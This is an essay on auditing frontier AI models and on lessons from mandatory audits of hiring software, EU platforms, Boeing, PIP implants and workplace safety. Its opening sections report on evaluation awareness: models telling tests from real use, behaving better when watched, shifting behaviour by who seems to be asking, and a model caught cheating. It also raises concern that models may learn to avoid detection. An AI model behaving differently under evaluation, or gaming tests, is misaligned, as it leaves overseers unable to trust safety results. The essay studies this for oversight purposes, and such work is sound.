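A test can be accurate and still mislead if the product behaves differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The limit was clear and the laboratory instruments worked, but passing the test did not show how much the cars polluted in normal driving. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

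Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Its developer might then be as misled as the auditor. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 12 models. Each model read records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and answered questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model did best. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 83%, but it used different conversations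 and questions, so comparing the two studies does not by itself show a trend.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured only whether a model can recognise a test. Evidence is mixed on whether models consider this possibility unprompted and whether they act on it.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent evaluation awareness. The model then behaved somewhat worse in certain tests, particularly by cooperating more with harmful instructions. It may therefore behave worse with real users than in ordinary tests. But the model may also use the same suspicion to spot real attempts at misuse, in which case the experiment weakened a useful defence. Anthropic later found some signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour, and called this a trend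 worth watching. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

Other research is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the conversation as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

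However, a model's silence is weak evidence that it has not noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six openly available models and found internal patterns in all six that helped distinguish tests from real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A model that noticed the tests but mentioned them less often might have received an equally unreliable assessment.

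A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity, and found that the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. According to Krywko, the written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but this was no longer visible in newer models.

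More testing does not correct for a model behaving better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but in only 0.1% of conversations that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, an auditor will observe misbehaviour in about 0.28% of them, just over a quarter of the true rate. A million tests would make the auditor's estimate very precise, but it would still be far too low.

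The closest equivalent to driving the cars on the road is to examine real use. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling real conversations also raises privacy questions, and an unreleased model has no ordinary customers, though it may have many users inside the company. With access to a model's internals, an auditor could also repeat Anthropic's experiment. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of evaluation awareness alongside their safety results, so readers can tell how easy each test was for the model to recognise.

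METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating fairly openly, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have improved or could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and that an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

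### Is it too early for a law?

One conclusion is that evaluation science is too young to write into law. A statute needs criteria that last for years, but the best-known coding test became unreliable within 18 months. A developer fined for failing a test could fairly argue that the test was unsound, and a court might agree. If a company must pass a test to sell its product, it also has a strong reason to train its models for that test.

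Supporters of legal audits can reply that much of an audit does not depend on this science or require anyone to measure a model's motives. An auditor can read the logs to check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, and compare them with the system card to check whether it left out bad results. Security specialists can try to steal a file that stands in for the model's weights.

They can add that a legal duty to test would help the science mature. Developers would have to pay for more tests, assessors would gain experience, and researchers would get results from companies that now publish little. Thurnherr and colleagues list binding mandates as one way to get companies to develop particular evaluations, or to spend part of their budget or computing power on improving evaluation methods. Brundage and colleagues want investment in auditing to start now, because mistakes will become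 more serious as AI systems become more capable.

Car emissions offer some support for this. The laboratory test was poor, but the law already limited emissions, so the authorities could act once researchers had measured the cars on the road. If governments had waited for a test that no manufacturer could cheat before they limited emissions, there would have been no limit to enforce. From 2017 the European Union added on-road tests for new types of car.

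The two sides are partly arguing about different laws. Weak measurements are a good reason to keep a numerical pass mark out of a statute for now, but not to let a developer hide its test records. It is less certain that a general duty to test would improve the science, because developers could meet it with many cheap tests of the same kind that teach little. For the science to improve, they would have to disclose their methods in enough detail for others to find the faults.

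Outsiders could check SWE-bench Verified because its questions were public, but public questions can end up in training data. Private questions stay out of training data for longer, but the public can't check their quality. As a compromise, an auditor could keep its questions secret from developers and let a second auditor examine them.

### What the standards bodies have produced

In the European Union, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and formally recognised. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the first set for the AI Act by April 2025 but missed the deadline. That October they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation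 was on quality management, which is again about processes.

This work is mainly for AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and would not give auditors a pass mark for frontier models. For those models, the Code of Practice stands in until suitable harmonised standards exist, and it lets each developer define its own acceptable level of risk.

In the United States, NIST's work on AI standards is voluntary. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of guidance on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models. Later that year, it began preparing early drafts on testing and documentation for standards bodies to develop further. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, covers an assessor's working conditions but doesn't set the results a model must achieve. The standards expected under California's SB 813 and the White House Accord are still to come. Compulsory audits start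 in Illinois in 2028, so legislators and standards bodies have about a year to decide how much those auditors should check beyond the developer's own framework.

### What an auditor could check today

The items on a possible audit list differ a great deal in how ready they are.

| Item | Readiness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer ran its tests and reported all the results | Ready | Auditors can compare logs, computing records and published documents |
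| Whether public statements match internal evidence | Ready | This is ordinary audit work, given access to documents and staff |
| Incident records | Mostly ready | Auditors can check them, but companies need a shared definition of an incident |
| Security of model weights | Mostly ready | Security testing is an established profession, though testers cannot fully imitate a hostile government |
| Safeguards against misuse | Partly ready | Testers can measure how long experts need to get past them, but a failed attempt proves little |
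| Dangerous capabilities | Partly ready | Tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one |
| How much a model helps novices | Not ready for a fixed limit | Trials are slow and expensive, and the results soon go out of date |
| Whether a model is misaligned | Not ready for a fixed limit | The model may recognise the test |
| Overall risk | Ready only as a reasoned opinion | Qualified reviewers can disagree about the same evidence |

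An auditor who checked only the first four items could give a company a clean report while its model remained dangerous. The auditor would have to state plainly in the report that it covered the company's conduct and security, not the safety of the model.

A test that is too weak to show that a model is safe can still justify action against it. Suppose 30 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks in the biology trial, compared with five of the 76 without it. That result would have been strong evidence that the models helped novices, even from a trial of that size, and regulators would not have needed to wait for a better trial. A law could therefore require developers to respond to a clearly bad result now, without treating a good result as proof of safety.

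## How existing mandatory audits have worked

A law that requires audits can fail because companies don't get them, or because nothing changes when they do. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, has had both problems. When it took effect in July 2023, New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

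### What New York's bias audits measure

Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and must have the test repeated every year. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnic group, but does not have to consider disability or age.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8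 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

An impact ratio can make a tool look fairer than it is when some applicants don't state their sex. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating it, and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced only 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that the audited tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule.

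Combining results from different jobs can hide bias too. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each kind of job but 1.0, meaning equal rates, when the two are combined. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that official guidance on the law does not address this difference.

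Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules leave much to the auditor, including what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, and whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same employer.

### Why so few employers posted one

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not apply to lower-paid work.

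The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight, and interviews and references 35% each, is outside the law, while a rival that gives the same software's score 40% could be covered. Only the employer knows which weights it uses. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

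Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, was not covered by it or hid the document.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win much more in court. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Judging by these interviews, many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low, so employers may be publishing mainly the good results.

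Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so researchers who want to know whether hiring has become fairer have to save the audits themselves.

The law had some effects. Groves and colleagues count it among the rules that have encouraged companies to have their AI systems checked. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them only for jobs outside New York. Nobody knows whether dropping the tools reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too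 and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

An employer that does publish a bad result can keep using the tool. The city's guidance states that employers need not act on an audit's outcome, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other discrimination laws still apply, and in December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be illegal because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. This gives employers more reason both to fix biased software and to avoid publishing evidence of the bias.

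### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, one caller was told to complain to the employer, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

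The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 possible problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these were companies whose published audits researchers had already found. So the department had missed possible problems among the employers that had done the most to comply, and its check did not cover employers that had published no audits.

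The department said it had no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and accepted another in part, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, say the law permits the department to look for violations itself, whereas Wright and colleagues had concluded that the law gave it no power to do so.

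The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 new posts and a 36-person division of data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of workers, which shows that it can secure large settlements under other laws. More staff would also help it enforce Local Law 144, but they would still have to work out which employers the law covers.

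Some other states require notices instead of audits. Connecticut's new law on hiring software borrows from New York's but requires employers to tell people about the software, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### The audits of Europe's largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes it much clearer who needs an audit than the New York law, under which an employer can avoid one by deciding that its software isn't covered. The Act's strictest rules, including the audit requirement, apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publicly names each one. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations, and the EU's General Court ruled against both in 2025.

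Under Article 37, each of these platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor may not sell it other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee cannot depend on the result, and no auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

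The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report what it has done about them or explain why it did something else. The platform then publishes the audit and its reply without confidential material, and the Commission gets the full versions. Publication is an advantage over many other audits of algorithms. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) says that auditors' reports often stay private, which makes it harder for the public to learn what a good audit involves.

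The first reports came out in late 2024. Most auditors were large accounting or consulting firms, such as EY, which audited Google and Meta, and FTI Consulting, which audited X. Several platforms received negative conclusions on particular duties, often procedural ones such as how users can report illegal content or what an advertisement archive must contain. Platforms promised to correct some of these faults and disputed others, sometimes because they interpreted the law differently from the auditor.

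In 2021, before this system began, the researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a few very large platforms could gain too much influence over the auditors competing for their business. Others have criticised the reports for containing more about procedures than about whether a platform is harmful. An auditor can count how many complaints a platform answered on time, but has no agreed measure of whether the platform's recommendations damage teenagers' mental health. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones of most public interest.

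The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to data. The audits did not prompt that case, which the Commission had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed. There is no good evidence on whether the audits have made platforms safer. Every platform above the threshold must be audited, which leaves researchers with few similar unaudited companies for comparison.

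The Digital Services Act has produced regular audits with public findings and replies from the audited companies, which Local Law 144 mostly has not. The Digital Services Act's effect on users is still unknown.

### Two failures of delegated checking

Government agencies often leave part of a check to private companies, sometimes to the company that makes the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings activated the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. Investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software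 activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents with this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its outside certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants or the business records that would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled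 in 2017 that the law at the time had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or test products, though they did have to respond to warning signs. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

### Safety inspections that reduced injuries

Workplace inspections provide much better evidence that a compulsory check can make people safer. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injury claims fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made firms more likely to close. They estimated that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in injury costs over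 five years.

This study is unusually convincing because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random. If inspectors had gone only to workplaces with a recent accident, injuries would probably have fallen anyway, because a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. A later study of random federal inspections by the same three researchers found a similar effect, with about 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

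Publishing inspection results can also improve compliance at workplaces that nobody has inspected. Johnson (2020) found that after a federal agency began issuing press releases about serious violations, nearby workplaces in the same industry followed the rules more closely. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

### What the better systems have in common

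Five features help to explain the differences between these cases.

| Case | Clear coverage | Funded enforcer | Rechecks | Published results | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | No; employers judge for themselves | Weak; the city relied on complaints | Few, and the city missed likely faults | Partly; a summary on the employer's website | None in this law |
| EU platform audits | Yes; the Commission names the platforms | Yes; fees from platforms help to pay for it | The Commission can investigate | Yes, with redactions | Correct the fault or explain; breaches can lead to fines |
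| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes, but it delegated much of the work | Too few to discover what Boeing's employees knew | Little | Yes |
| PIP implants | Yes | Government regulators relied on the certifier | Almost none until 2010 | Little beyond a certificate | Yes |
| California inspections | Yes | Yes; state inspectors | Inspectors can return | Yes; violations are public | Yes, with fines |

Clear coverage and a duty to correct are not enough if the authorities rely on people who do not look for the problem or do not report it. This happened with Boeing and PIP, although both had legal duties to make a safe product. In California, state inspectors examined the danger at the workplace and could order the employer to remove it. The Gujarat reform that made private auditors more honest also included rechecks.

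These comparisons suggest that a legislature should worry about the enforcer as well as the auditor, although the cases differ in too many other ways to show how much each feature contributes. New York required independent auditors, but the city hardly examined their work, and university researchers and campaigners collected much of what the public knows about it. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular studies of AI audit quality.

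### How far the cases resemble frontier AI

The platform audits are the closest comparison because frontier developers, like the platforms, are few, rich and secretive. A public authority could easily name the developers that need an audit, so deciding who is covered would be simpler than in New York, where thousands of employers use hiring software. A law could still create a similar gap if it applied only to models that developers themselves judged dangerous.

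Boeing also resembles frontier developers in that its engineers understood the aircraft better than the regulator did, which was a large part of the reason for delegating to them. The same argument supports internal testing of AI. The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator can use the company's experts but needs its own ways to learn of a worrying test result. An AI developer that knew when auditors were coming could also deceive them, as PIP did, by scheduling its riskiest experiments for another week. An auditor with continuous access to computing records would be harder to fool in this way.

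Workplace inspection has the best evidence but is the least like a frontier AI audit. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and there are decades of data on how often such saws injure people. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Even for less serious incidents, there are too few developers for a study like the one in California. If a developer had about 80 losses of control a year and audits reduced the rate by 9.4%, the expected total for the next year would be about 72. But chance alone could easily move the total up or down by 15 or more, so nobody could tell from one developer's figures whether the audits had worked.

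### Cost, delay, small firms and relocation

Legally required audits usually cost large companies little compared with their revenue. Before the Digital Services Act became law, the European Commission estimated that the Act's audits would cost each platform from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand euros a year. The Illinois audits will also apply only to large developers, though staff time and any changes the auditor recommends will add to the cost.

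Mandatory audits can be a serious burden for small firms. After the Enron scandal, American law required listed companies to have an auditor check their internal financial controls. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which this rule first applied, and found that the rule roughly doubled audit fees for those just above. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's check. A similar exemption would be harder to justify for a small company with a very capable AI model.

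Whether an audit delays a product depends on whether the company needs it before selling. Platforms can keep operating while an auditor examines them, so the EU's yearly audits do not hold up new features. Medical devices need a certificate before they can be sold. After the PIP scandal, the EU made its certification rules much stricter, and certifiers could not keep up. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 8,000 applications under the new rules and received about 2,000 certificates. The EU then postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed. A law that required a full audit before every advanced AI release could cause a similar queue, because only a few dozen organisations can test these systems.

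Evidence is mixed on whether companies move to avoid audits. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan (2008) found that after American audit rules became stricter, large foreign companies were about as likely as before to list their shares in New York rather than on London's main market, but small ones became less likely to choose an American exchange. Frontier developers are more like the large companies, and moving may not help them if a law covers every company that sells in the jurisdiction. The EU's platform rules cover American and Chinese companies because they have users in Europe. A developer could still keep its newest model out of a state that requires an audit, much as one employer kept its hiring software out of New York.
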